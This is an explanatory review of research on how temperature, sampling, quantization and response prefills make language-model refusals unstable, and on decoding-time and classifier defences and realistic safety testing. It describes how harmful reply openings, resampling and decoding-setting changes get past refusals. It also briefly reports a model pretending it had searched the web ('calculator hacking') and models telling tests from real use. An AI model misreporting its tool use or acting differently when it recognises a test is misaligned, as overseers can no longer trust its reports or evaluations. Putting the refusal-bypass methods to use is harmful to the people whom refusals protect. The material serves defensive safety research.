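In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how sampling changes refusals in four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models were given 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no added attack text. Each model replied to every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and without truncation. A language model then labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

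Larsen's Safety Stability Index (SSI) is the share of a prompt's replies that have the most common label:

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

One request for copyrighted text got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its SSI was 11/20, or 0.55. An SSI of 1 means all the labels matched, and the minimum is about one third. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI is below 0.8.

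The flip rate is the share of prompts with at least two different labels. These are the flip rates in percent, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge:

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

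The average rose from 7.8 percent at temperature 0 to 19.4 percent at temperature 1, with about half of the increase occurring by 0.3. A developer who lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.3 therefore gets only part of the stability of greedy decoding.

The last column is higher partly because it covers more replies. If a model refuses a request 95 percent of the time, the chance of seeing at least one other label is 23 percent in five replies and 64 percent in 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of replies per prompt therefore aren't directly comparable. The SSI depends much less on the number of replies, and its average within one temperature fell only from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1.

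Many flips were also less serious than a change from refusal to full compliance. Across the four models, 24.9 percent of prompts flipped, but the rate fell to 11.4 percent when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals. More than half of the flipping prompts therefore moved only between refusals and partial answers.

The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword, and 89.3 percent of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22 percent of hacking prompts, 20 percent of misinformation prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. He suggests that models are less consistent where the boundary of harm is unclear. The flip rate for a whole test set can therefore be a poor measure of how consistently models handle the most dangerous requests. A test set with fewer copyright prompts would probably have produced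 a much lower rate.

Prompts that got more full answers tended to be less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. This relationship is partly arithmetic, because the models refused most prompts nearly every time, so a prompt that got some full answers usually had mixed labels.

### Flips at temperature zero and disagreement between judges

Even at temperature zero, 5 to 12 percent of prompts flipped, probably in part because of rounding differences between batches. Llama's five greedy replies were identical for 73.4 percent of prompts, compared with only 17.6 percent for Qwen 2.5.

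The judge caused other flips. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. If it was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would account for about 50 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of the 643 prompts with identical replies. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably caused some of the measured instability.

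The choice of judge mattered too. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B label the replies from two of the models. Llama's labels matched Claude 3.5 Haiku's on 89.1 percent of them, but Claude labelled 2,915 replies as full compliance and Llama only 1,955. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. The lower figure may not be more accurate, because the replies he removed probably included many real borderline cases.

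Other tests support the view that scoring accounts for many flips at temperature zero. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* looked for safety labels that changed with the batch. A closer check of 63 candidates found only 17 real changes in behaviour, implying a rate of 0.16 percent over the full set. In a follow-up test, ordinary kernels reproduced 22 of 55 label changes and batch-invariant kernels reproduced none, so batching did cause some of them. But across 15 models, safety labels were no more likely to flip than labels for ordinary tasks.

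### Whether a higher temperature causes more harm

In Larsen's data, full compliance was least common (3.0 percent) at a temperature of 1. He suggests that some replies at this temperature were too incoherent to address the request. But he didn't measure coherence, and Llama 3.1 8B still solved most of the GSM8K problems at this temperature in the min-p researchers' tests, so incoherence may not be the whole explanation. Sampling may also have added refusals that greedy decoding never produces, as it did for request B.

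*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models refuse harmful requests far less often when they reason first. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters failed to refuse 70.9 percent of the requests in the StrongReject test set with reasoning on, and 3.1 percent with it off. The paper's training method, PreSafe, teaches a model to decide, before it starts reasoning, whether to refuse.

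Chen and colleagues then varied the temperature, top-p and top-k for two models trained this way. They tested the models on StrongReject and 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests. Harmful output generally increased as sampling became more random. Temperature had a larger effect than top-p or top-k, and harmful output on WildJailbreak rose markedly when temperature exceeded 0.8.

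The judge in this experiment, GPT-4o-mini, probably overstated the harm. In a separate comparison of four judges, about a quarter of the replies it labeled as successful attacks were rated safe by a majority of the judges. False alarms could explain the upward trend only if they became more common at higher temperatures, which is possible if the replies became harder to read.

The two studies differ in their models, prompts and judges, so they don't directly contradict each other. Refusal and compliance may be closer in probability for disguised requests than for plain ones, which would give temperature more influence. The effect of temperature also varies by model family. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found that average harmfulness was always higher at 0.7 for models based on Llama, but found no clear effect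 for those based on Mistral. A developer therefore can't assume that the safest temperature for one model is the safest for another.

### Average harm and stability

A model's average rate of harmful replies can change independently of how consistently it responds to each prompt. Suppose one model always answers 5 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the rest. A second model answers each of 50 requests 10 percent of the time and always refuses the other 50. Both give harmful replies 5 percent of the time. With five replies per request, the flip rate, which is the share of requests that get both refusals and harmful replies, is zero for the first model and about 20 percent for the second.

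The difference affects how a developer can respond. The first model's failures are easy to find and may share a cause, such as a topic its training missed. The second model's failures are spread over many requests, and testing each request once would reveal only about five of the 50. A user refused by the second model could also get an answer by asking again.

The average can also stay the same when verdicts flip in opposite directions. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), repeated greedy runs changed between 1.0 and 4.3 percent of the verdicts, but the changes nearly cancelled out.

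The same thing can happen at high temperatures. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The model refused 83.5 percent of the harmful requests under greedy decoding and 85.1 percent when sampling at a temperature of 2. But an average of 5.5 percent of all the harmful and harmless prompts it refused under greedy decoding no longer got a coherent refusal at the higher temperature, and new refusals of other prompts made up for the loss.

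### Quantization and temperature together

Deployers often quantize a model to save memory and sample at a moderate temperature, and each could worsen the other's effect on safety. Prasad and Pal (2026) tested this in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* with nine instruction-tuned models from six families. They combined three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) with six temperatures from 0 to 1, which gave 161 configurations and about 322,000 replies. Six models judged the replies.

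Quantization had little effect on safety for most models. With 4-bit weights, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that succeed) stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, whose rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. Temperature had a larger effect on stability. For vulnerable models, the flip rate reached 53.0 percent at a temperature of 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

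Quantization and temperature changes didn't systematically worsen each other's effects. Prasad and Pal's index of the combined effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where a negative value means the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate ones. A developer can therefore learn a good deal by testing each change separately, although the final combination still needs its own test.

However, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) warns that a quantized model can become less safe even if it keeps its general quality. Storing the KV cache in fewer bits can also reduce refusals. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested this on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals, while its perplexity, a common measure of quality, rose by only 3 percent. The number of bits at which refusals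 collapsed varied so much between model families that they found no setting that was safe for all of them.

These findings are compatible, because quantization can be usually harmless and still cause problems in a few cases. Quality scores don't reliably reveal those cases, so a deployer who quantizes a model should measure its refusals directly.

### Scoring incoherent text

At high temperatures, some replies are nonsense rather than refusals or answers. Suppose 100 harmful requests produce 80 refusals, 5 harmful answers and 15 passages of nonsense. The measured harm rate is 20 percent if every reply except a refusal counts as a failure, but 5 percent if only harmful answers count. Raising the temperature could therefore make the same model appear more dangerous or safer, depending on the scoring rule.

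Howard and colleagues had this problem with Llama 3.1 8B. Their detector classed 70.5 percent of the replies generated with the model's default truncation as incoherent at a temperature of 1.5, and 99.97 percent at 2. They switched this model to p-less sampling, which kept its text readable. They also counted incoherent replies separately in all their tests.

Even so, incoherence affected some results. On the WildJailbreak prompts, Qwen3.8-27B refused 88.3 percent of harmful requests under greedy decoding and 78.7 percent when sampling at a temperature of 2. The detector flagged up to 7.2 percent of the replies in that test as incoherent, so much of the apparent fall in refusals may have come from nonsense replies rather than harmful answers.

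Refusals also become harder to recognise because their wording changes. Howard and colleagues took the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, drew 10,190 sampled replies at each temperature, and classified them:

| Reply | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
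| Coherent reply that doesn't refuse | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Between temperatures of 1 and 2, coherent replies that didn't refuse became more common by only about 2 points, but a program that recognised refusals only by standard openings would measure a 25-point fall in refusals.

Howard and colleagues instead used a majority vote among three classifiers applied to the whole reply. The vote matched the majority of three human readers on 45 of 50 replies. It labeled the other five as refusals when most of the readers didn't, so it may slightly overstate how often models refuse.

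### Refusal-gated decoding

Some developers want the variety of a high temperature without losing refusals. Refusal-gated decoding, the method that Howard and colleagues propose, uses greedy decoding to check whether the model would refuse and samples only if it wouldn't:

1. Process the prompt and keep its KV cache.
2. Generate up to three tokens with greedy decoding. After each one, compare the text with a list of known refusal openings. A lone "I" still counts as a match, because it could become "I cannot".
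3. If the text stops matching every opening on the list, discard it and sample a new reply from the original prompt at the chosen temperature.
4. If it still matches after three tokens, continue with greedy decoding and keep checking. Return the greedy reply if it still matches when it ends or reaches the length limit. Otherwise, discard it and sample as in step 3.

The short greedy text, called a probe, affects only which route the software takes. Because the software discards the probe before sampling, a sampled reply has the same distribution as it would without the check. Some other safeguards instead alter the token probabilities for every request.

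The list combines common refusal openings with others learned separately for each model. To find the model-specific openings, Howard and colleagues generated replies to a set of training prompts, had a classifier label the refusals, and looked for openings that weren't among the common ones. They kept an opening only if at least 98 percent of the training replies that began with it were refusals. This added 2 to 20 openings per model.

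The tests covered seven models and 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, with ten random seeds at each temperature. The main measure, the share of greedy refusals preserved, is how often a prompt that the model refuses under greedy decoding still gets a coherent refusal. At a temperature of 2, this share averaged 91.9 percent with ordinary sampling and 98.3 percent with the new method.

The improvement is clearer over repeated samples. With ordinary sampling, 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the prompts a model refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts, depending on the model. Refusal-gated decoding reduced this to between 1.5 and 11.9 percent. Repeating a prompt is less likely to get past a refusal with this method because the software usually returns the same greedy refusal each time.

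The check adds little time because most probes end after one to three tokens and the sampled reply reuses the prompt's cache. It added 2.2 to 4.3 percent to the median response time for prompts that the model doesn't refuse. Generating a whole greedy reply first nearly doubled the time and preserved about the same share of refusals as the check. A variant that predicts refusals from the model's internal activations added at most 0.5 percent, but for six of the seven models this figure excludes the time needed to compute the prediction.

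Prompt classifiers, which screen requests before the model replies, are the obvious alternative to refusal-gated decoding. Two of those tested preserved a similar share of refusals, but they also switched the model to greedy decoding on many prompts that it would have answered, up to 77 percent of them on one test set. Refusal-gated decoding left at least 98.1 percent of such prompts to ordinary sampling, so it preserves far more of the variety that a developer wants from a high temperature.

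For Qwen2.5-7B, the software still failed to recognise 20.3 percent of greedy refusals, many of which changed the subject or criticised the request without using a standard opening. About four-fifths of the sampled replies to these prompts were refusals anyway, so the model's overall loss was only 4.3 percent. All the tests limited replies to 128 tokens and ran the models without reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length before they answer.

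A more basic limit is that the method can't correct mistakes the model makes under greedy decoding. If the model answers a harmful request under greedy decoding, the software passes the request on to ordinary sampling. The method also keeps mistaken refusals, which ordinary sampling sometimes avoids. As a result, Gemma 4 E4B answered 68.5 percent of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, another safety test, down from 76.6 percent with ordinary sampling.

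Lowering the temperature is simpler if an application doesn't need so much variety, and it requires no extra software. With ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, the seven models preserved an average of 96.8 percent of the refusals they gave with greedy decoding, which is most of the improvement from 91.9 to 98.3 percent.

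## The first tokens of a reply and safety

Refusal-gated decoding can make its first check after only a few tokens because most refusals start in one of a few standard ways. The opening also influences the rest of the reply, since the model computes the probabilities for each new token from the prompt and all the reply tokens so far. A refusal is by far the most likely continuation after "I cannot", while a reply that has started to answer will most likely go on to complete the answer.

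The probability of a harmful reply is therefore roughly a product:

p(harmful reply) = p(answering opening) × p(harmful continuation | answering opening)

Suppose that before safety training, a model begins to answer a harmful request 80 percent of the time, and gives harmful content in 90 percent of those cases, so 72 percent of its replies are harmful. If training reduces only the chance of an answering opening, to 0.1 percent, the rate of harmful replies falls to 0.09 percent, and the model looks almost perfectly safe in ordinary tests. But if anything else produces an answering opening, such as an unlucky draw at a high temperature, the model still gives harmful content 90 percent of the time.

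### Where safety training changes the distribution

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this pattern shallow safety alignment. They looked for it in Llama 2 and Gemma, using HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1 percent of its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

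In one experiment, base models, which have had no safety training, were given a short refusal as the start of their reply. Llama 2's rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the opening, and Gemma's fell from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent. Changing only a few tokens can therefore achieve much of what safety training does.

To see whether training takes this shortcut, they compared each chat model with its base model at every position of a harmful answer that another model had written. The KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions was much larger at the first few positions than at later ones, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. The divergence reflects the effects of all the training that turned the base model into a chat model, not only safety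 training, but the result fits the experiment with refusal openings.

Qi and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. People who write training examples don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already starts its replies with refusals almost never generates a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what would follow one.

### Training a model to recover

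Their remedy was to write the missing examples. Each consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. They set k to zero half the time and otherwise drew it evenly from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary instructions and the model's original replies, so that it would stay useful. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on HEx-PHI:

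| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial text added to the prompt | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varied temperature, top-k and top-p | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The last row repeats the 2023 attack by Huang and colleagues, which changed only the decoding settings. The improvement in that row supports the idea that random sampling had worked by getting past the few refusal tokens at the start of a reply. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

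Adversarial prompts still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time, and fine-tuning on harmful data could undo the protection. The test used harmful openings no longer than those in the training examples, so it doesn't show whether the protection holds deeper into a reply.

### Tests on newer models

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested longer harmful openings, of up to 2,500 tokens. On the AdvBench requests, 25 tokens reduced refusal rates from about 100 percent to below 10 percent for several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 tokens. A Gemma 2 model with recovery training refused 47 to 61 percent of requests after 500 harmful tokens, depending on the test set, while the same model without it refused almost none. Recovery training therefore still helps after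 longer openings, but its effect weakens as they get longer.

These rates may be somewhat too low. Zhang and colleagues counted a refusal only if a standard phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, so a reply that changed the subject or stopped later would count as a failure.

Newer training methods can push the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 9.0 with its method, compared with 3.3 with a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The measurements stopped at position 128, so they don't show whether the effect lasts in replies of thousands of tokens.

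### Models that reason before answering

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found little sign that models reconsider while reasoning, although the many tokens between the prompt and the visible answer should give them room to do so. The study covered four open-weight models, from the Qwen, Olmo, Phi and GPT-OSS families.

A simple classifier was trained to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using the model's internal vector at the first thinking token. Given one reply that ended in refusal and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 84 to 95 percent of the time. The text of the first token was almost useless for this prediction. The internal vectors became much more predictive near the end of prefill, before the decoding method had picked any tokens. In these models, the first tokens of a reply may therefore reflect a decision about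 whether to refuse more than they cause it.

Ri and colleagues next cut the thinking short at various points and generated eight answers from each. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, 4q(1 − q) measures how unsettled the outcome still is, from 0 when all or none are refusals to 1 when half are. After the first fifth of the thinking, the average over many prompts was already below 0.2, which is about the value for a 95/5 split. Switching thinking on changed the usual outcome for only 3 to 30 percent of prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

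An early decision can still be a good one, since many requests are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. But long reasoning about safety rules is weak evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. About 74 percent of the apparent reversals in the reasoning text came after the outcome was settled.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a different pattern in several reasoning models with partial safety training. Their internal refusal signal persisted through the thinking, then dropped sharply at the last tokens before the visible answer. Protecting the start of the thinking wouldn't be enough for such models, because the signal drops later.

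Training can teach a model to decide whether to refuse a request before it starts reasoning. Before training with PreSafe, Chen and colleagues' method for doing this, six reasoning models failed to refuse between 26 and 67 percent of StrongReject requests. Afterwards, they failed to refuse between 3 and 7 percent. Models trained this way should also be tested on harmless requests, because Ri and colleagues found that the training-based defences they examined worked largely by making models refuse more requests of every kind.

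### Response prefill and its withdrawal

With a response prefill, the developer, rather than the model, chooses the opening of the reply. Most uses are unrelated to safety, such as starting a table or a block of code, keeping a fictional character's voice consistent, setting the language of the reply, or continuing a reply that reached the length limit.

The same control can weaken refusals. When the opening of a reply is fixed, the model doesn't choose the first tokens, where it would normally begin to refuse and where shallow safety training has most of its effect. A good refusal rate in ordinary use therefore doesn't guarantee a good one with a fixed opening, even if the weights and the prompt are the same.

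Claude Fable 5.2, like Claude Opus 4.6, rejects response prefills. For both models, Anthropic offers system prompt instructions and structured outputs as alternatives. If a reply is cut off, the developer can ask for the rest in a new message, although the model may not resume exactly where it stopped.

This stops customers of the service from choosing how a reply starts, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can still do so, and can also remove any safety check from the software. The defences below therefore can't restrain people who run the model themselves, and are useful mainly to operators who want their own service to be safe.

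### SafeDecoding: reweighting two tokens

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, started from the observation that refusal openings usually remain among the most probable tokens even when a jailbreak succeeds. Their method makes those tokens more likely. It needs a second version of the model, called the expert, which they fine-tuned on refusals of 36 harmful requests. For each of the first two tokens, the software does the following:

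1. Run both models and keep the tokens that rank near the top for both, going down the two rankings until they share at least five.
2. Give each of these tokens the score p(v) + α × [p_expert(v) − p(v)], with α = 3, and rescale.
3. Pick a token from the result.

After that, the original model continues alone. Suppose a reply has only two possible openings, an answer and a refusal. The original model assigns them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, while the expert assigns them 45 and 55 percent. The answer's score becomes 0.60 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.15, and the refusal's becomes 0.40 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.85.

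The same arithmetic can produce mistaken refusals. If the original model would refuse a harmless question 5 percent of the time and the expert 25 percent, neither would refuse under greedy decoding, but the combined score for refusal is 0.05 + 3 × 0.20 = 0.65, so the combination refuses.

On Vicuna 7B, a chat model with weak safeguards, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded 40 to 100 percent of the time without a defence and 0 to 9 percent with SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding made generation take 7 percent longer on Vicuna and 3 percent longer on Llama 2. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2.

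General tests contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they can miss the main side effect, which is that the model refuses such questions. Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Root Defence Strategies*, tested SafeDecoding on questions of this kind from XSTest. Refusals rose on all five models they tested, for example from 12 to 64 percent on Llama 3 8B.

### AlignBeam: borrowing refusals from another model

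SafeDecoding requires two models with the same vocabulary. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) removed this restriction with AlignBeam, released in June 2026. They designed it for models that have lost refusals through fine-tuning for a field such as medicine or finance. A small model with good safety training, the anchor, helps choose the opening:

1. Turn the anchor's 50 most probable next tokens into text, and look up each piece of text in the specialist model's vocabulary. Drop any that don't match a single token, which is about 12 percent of them when the models come from different families.
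2. Give each remaining token the average of the two models' probabilities, and start three candidate replies with the top three.
3. Extend each candidate in the same way to six tokens.
4. Let the specialist finish each candidate alone, then have a small judge model rate them for harm and return the safest.

Across five models, the average refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 38.1 to 91.5 percent. Accuracy on mathematics and medical questions fell by only 0.4 points. The method takes about five times as long as ordinary decoding. With a single candidate and no judge, it takes about twice as long and keeps around 80 percent of the gain.

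The anchor also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. With Llama 3.1 8B, refusals on XSTest rose from 5.6 to 40.0 percent. Changing the anchor's weight didn't help much on another test of mistaken refusals, so a developer would have to find a better anchor.

### Whether protecting the opening is enough

For plain harmful requests, influencing only the first few tokens is nearly enough. On AdvBench, AlignBeam's refusal rate with Llama 3.1 8B was 30.4 percent when the anchor influenced only the choice of starting token, and 92.7 percent after three further mixed steps. Using more than six mixed steps added little.

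AlignBeam helped much less with disguised requests, raising the average refusal rate on WildJailbreak only from 19.5 to 21.0 percent. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gain to harmful content that appears after the mixed opening. But the small anchor may also fail to detect the disguised requests that the specialist misses, in which case a longer mixed opening wouldn't help.

Replies that refuse and then comply are clearer evidence. When Chawla and colleagues mixed six tokens, a mathematics model from DeepSeek began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, so they had to extend the mixing to 20 tokens. Xu and colleagues saw the same reversal in 31 of 250 replies with SafeDecoding. They measured attack success by searching for refusal phrases, which would count such a reply as safe, although GPT-4's separate ratings of harm were also low. *SafeThinker* (2026) attributes the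 reversal to shallow alignment, in which, after the first few tokens, the model's probabilities drift back towards those it had before safety training.

Harm can also appear late in a reply that does not open with a refusal. A long story or piece of software may be harmless for a thousand tokens before it turns into instructions for something dangerous, and checking the first six tokens would not reveal this. A service that produces long replies must therefore keep checking past the opening.

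### Root Defence Strategies: checking every token

At every step of the reply, the method from Zeng and colleagues (ACL 2025) takes the model's top-k candidates for the next token, estimates the internal vector each would lead to, and scores these vectors with a small classifier. It then picks the candidate with the safest score. The classifier needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests for training.

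Because the check never switches off, a reply can change course after a bad start. In one published example, the reply begins as if to answer a question about stealing a car, then says in the same sentence that doing so is inadvisable and illegal. The table compares the method with SafeDecoding, using HEx-PHI for harmful requests and XSTest for harmless ones, in percent:

| Model and outcome | No defence | SafeDecoding | Root Defence |
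|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, harmful requests answered | 89 | 21 | 16 |
| Vicuna 7B, harmless requests refused | 4 | 64 | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B, harmful requests answered | 46 | 6 | 4 |
| Vicuna 13B, harmless requests refused | 20 | 72 | 12 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmful requests answered | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmless requests refused | 64 | 96 | 64 |

The advantage on harmless requests is large, but nearly all the XSTest figures are multiples of four, which suggests that the test used only about 25 questions. Ratings of ordinary replies fell slightly, from 4.49 to 4.38 out of 5 for Vicuna 13B and from 4.63 to 4.42 for Llama 2. The method can't help when none of the top-k candidates leads to a safe reply.

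Zeng and colleagues report that their method generates 73 tokens per second on Vicuna 7B, compared with 42 for the undefended model. It is faster because a component borrowed from speculative decoding predicts the internal vectors with little compute. Without that component, it generated 21 tokens per second. An undefended model could use speculative decoding too, so the comparison does not show that the safety checks themselves make generation faster. Checking safety at every token slows generation substantially, but a good approximation can make up for the lost speed.

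### Classifiers that can stop a reply

An operator can also leave token selection unchanged and run a classifier on the reply as it is generated. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical system. The classifier labels the prompt, then labels each reply token as safe, unsafe or controversial as it arrives, and the surrounding software can interrupt at any point. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) uses a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, which produces a verdict for every partial reply in a single pass. Its policy explicitly classifies a reply that refuses and then complies as unsafe.

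Other designs, such as *Run One, Get Two* (2026), avoid running a second model by reading the internal vectors of the model that is writing the reply. *PGuard* (2026) can also save time by scoring only a sample of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that these vectors are most informative at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Their software periodically makes a temporary copy of the reply, adds that marker and classifies the resulting vector. This caught nearly all harmful text up to 2,500 tokens into a reply and flagged only 0.4 percent of harmless XSTest requests on Gemma 2 9B. Each check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, while a separate guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds for a reply of 10,000 tokens.

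A classifier has to decide how much of a reply it needs before judging it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found that after 30 percent of a reply, classifiers reached about 85 to 95 percent of the score they got on the full reply. This is good on average but doesn't help when the harmful part comes in the last third. *Run One, Get Two* reports that training only on finished replies can make a classifier slow to react. But when *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared two existing classifiers with human annotations on 300 replies, the classifiers often intervened before any unsafe content had appeared, probably because they reacted to keywords.

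Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely, because a small risk per token adds up over a long reply. Operators should therefore measure false alarms per reply rather than per token. *SentGuard* (2026) checks after each sentence instead, and it still saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens on unsafe replies, depending on the test set.

Checking the whole reply can block more harmful requests than protecting its opening, but it can also block more harmless ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, Chawla and colleagues found that filtering finished replies with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, blocked 98.2 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 79.6 percent for AlignBeam. It also blocked 34.6 percent of the harmless requests in a difficult test, compared with 22.3 percent for AlignBeam.

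With a streaming classifier, the user may read some harmful text before the reply stops. Holding back the latest 50 tokens would reduce this risk. At the 5.1 milliseconds per token in the earlier H100 example, it would delay the text by about a quarter of a second. Applications also have to handle the interruption. Claude Fable 5.2 runs safety classifiers and reports a refusal as the reason a reply ended. Anthropic tells developers to check for a refusal before reading the content, and offers an option that automatically sends some declined requests to an older Claude model.

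## Testing the configuration that users will meet

If a test uses different weights, decoding settings, serving software or safety filters from the live service, the failure rate it measures can be wrong by a large factor.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found such an error at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 generate the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The test predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the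 test software and the live service. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

A sound test has six steps:

1. Record the configuration.
2. Send the test prompts through that same configuration.
3. Draw several independent replies to each prompt.
4. Score the replies, and check the scorer against human judgements.
5. Calculate failure rates and intervals, treating each prompt as one unit.
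6. Repeat the test after any change.

### The configuration record

Suppose an online shop runs an open-weight model to answer customers' questions. Its record might look like this:

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, exact revision, 8-bit weights |
| Prompt | System prompt version 14, chat template, list of tools |
| Decoding | Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9; no penalties; limit of 800 tokens |
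| Serving | Engine version, type and number of GPUs, usual load |
| Cache | Prefix caching on, with the cache already in use |
| Filters | Version and threshold of the output classifier |
| Outside data | Help articles and order records as of 1 December |

Public institutes now recommend keeping similar records. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), recommends that evaluators save the model version, provider, prompt templates, sampling settings and full logs, and note whether safeguards were on. It also recommends several trials per test item, because replies vary even at temperature zero. Providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or quantization, so evaluators should first run a few items and compare the scores with published ones. The guidance covers automated capability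 tests but not red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) or tests of how a model tends to behave, so a developer who wants to measure refusals has to adapt it.

If the model uses tools, the record must also cover software outside the model, including parsers and retry rules. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving retrieved documents and tool results so that a tester can replay them, since a database can change even when the seed is fixed. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents at the bank Nubank with simulated customers and simulated tool results. Among the problems they caught was a serving configuration that lacked a tool-call parser, the software that turns the model's text into a request to another program. A test that judged only the wording of replies could have missed this problem.

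### Running the test under normal conditions

Batching and prefix caching can change a reply, so the test should run at a realistic load, with requests in random order and the cache already in use. If the software uses a fixed seed, testers should change it for each repetition, because otherwise the replies may be copies instead of independent samples. Testers should also save each reply before and after filtering, because a filter may hide a fault in the model.

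The prompts should also be realistic. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Recent conversations with personal details removed are a good source of prompts. Outside testers can use public collections such as WildChat, although forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data.

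### One greedy reply, the average or the worst of many

Suppose a model answers a question correctly under greedy decoding but gives a wrong answer in 2 percent of sampled replies. A single greedy run finds no failure. The average over many samples is close to 2 percent. In a set of 50 samples, the chance of at least one failure is 64 percent. All three results are correct, but they suit different decisions:

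| Measure | What it estimates | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy reply | What the model does when it always takes the top token | Whether an edit has broken something, or whether to release a service that uses greedy decoding |
| Average over samples | The share of replies that fail | Which setting to use, and how many users will get a bad reply |
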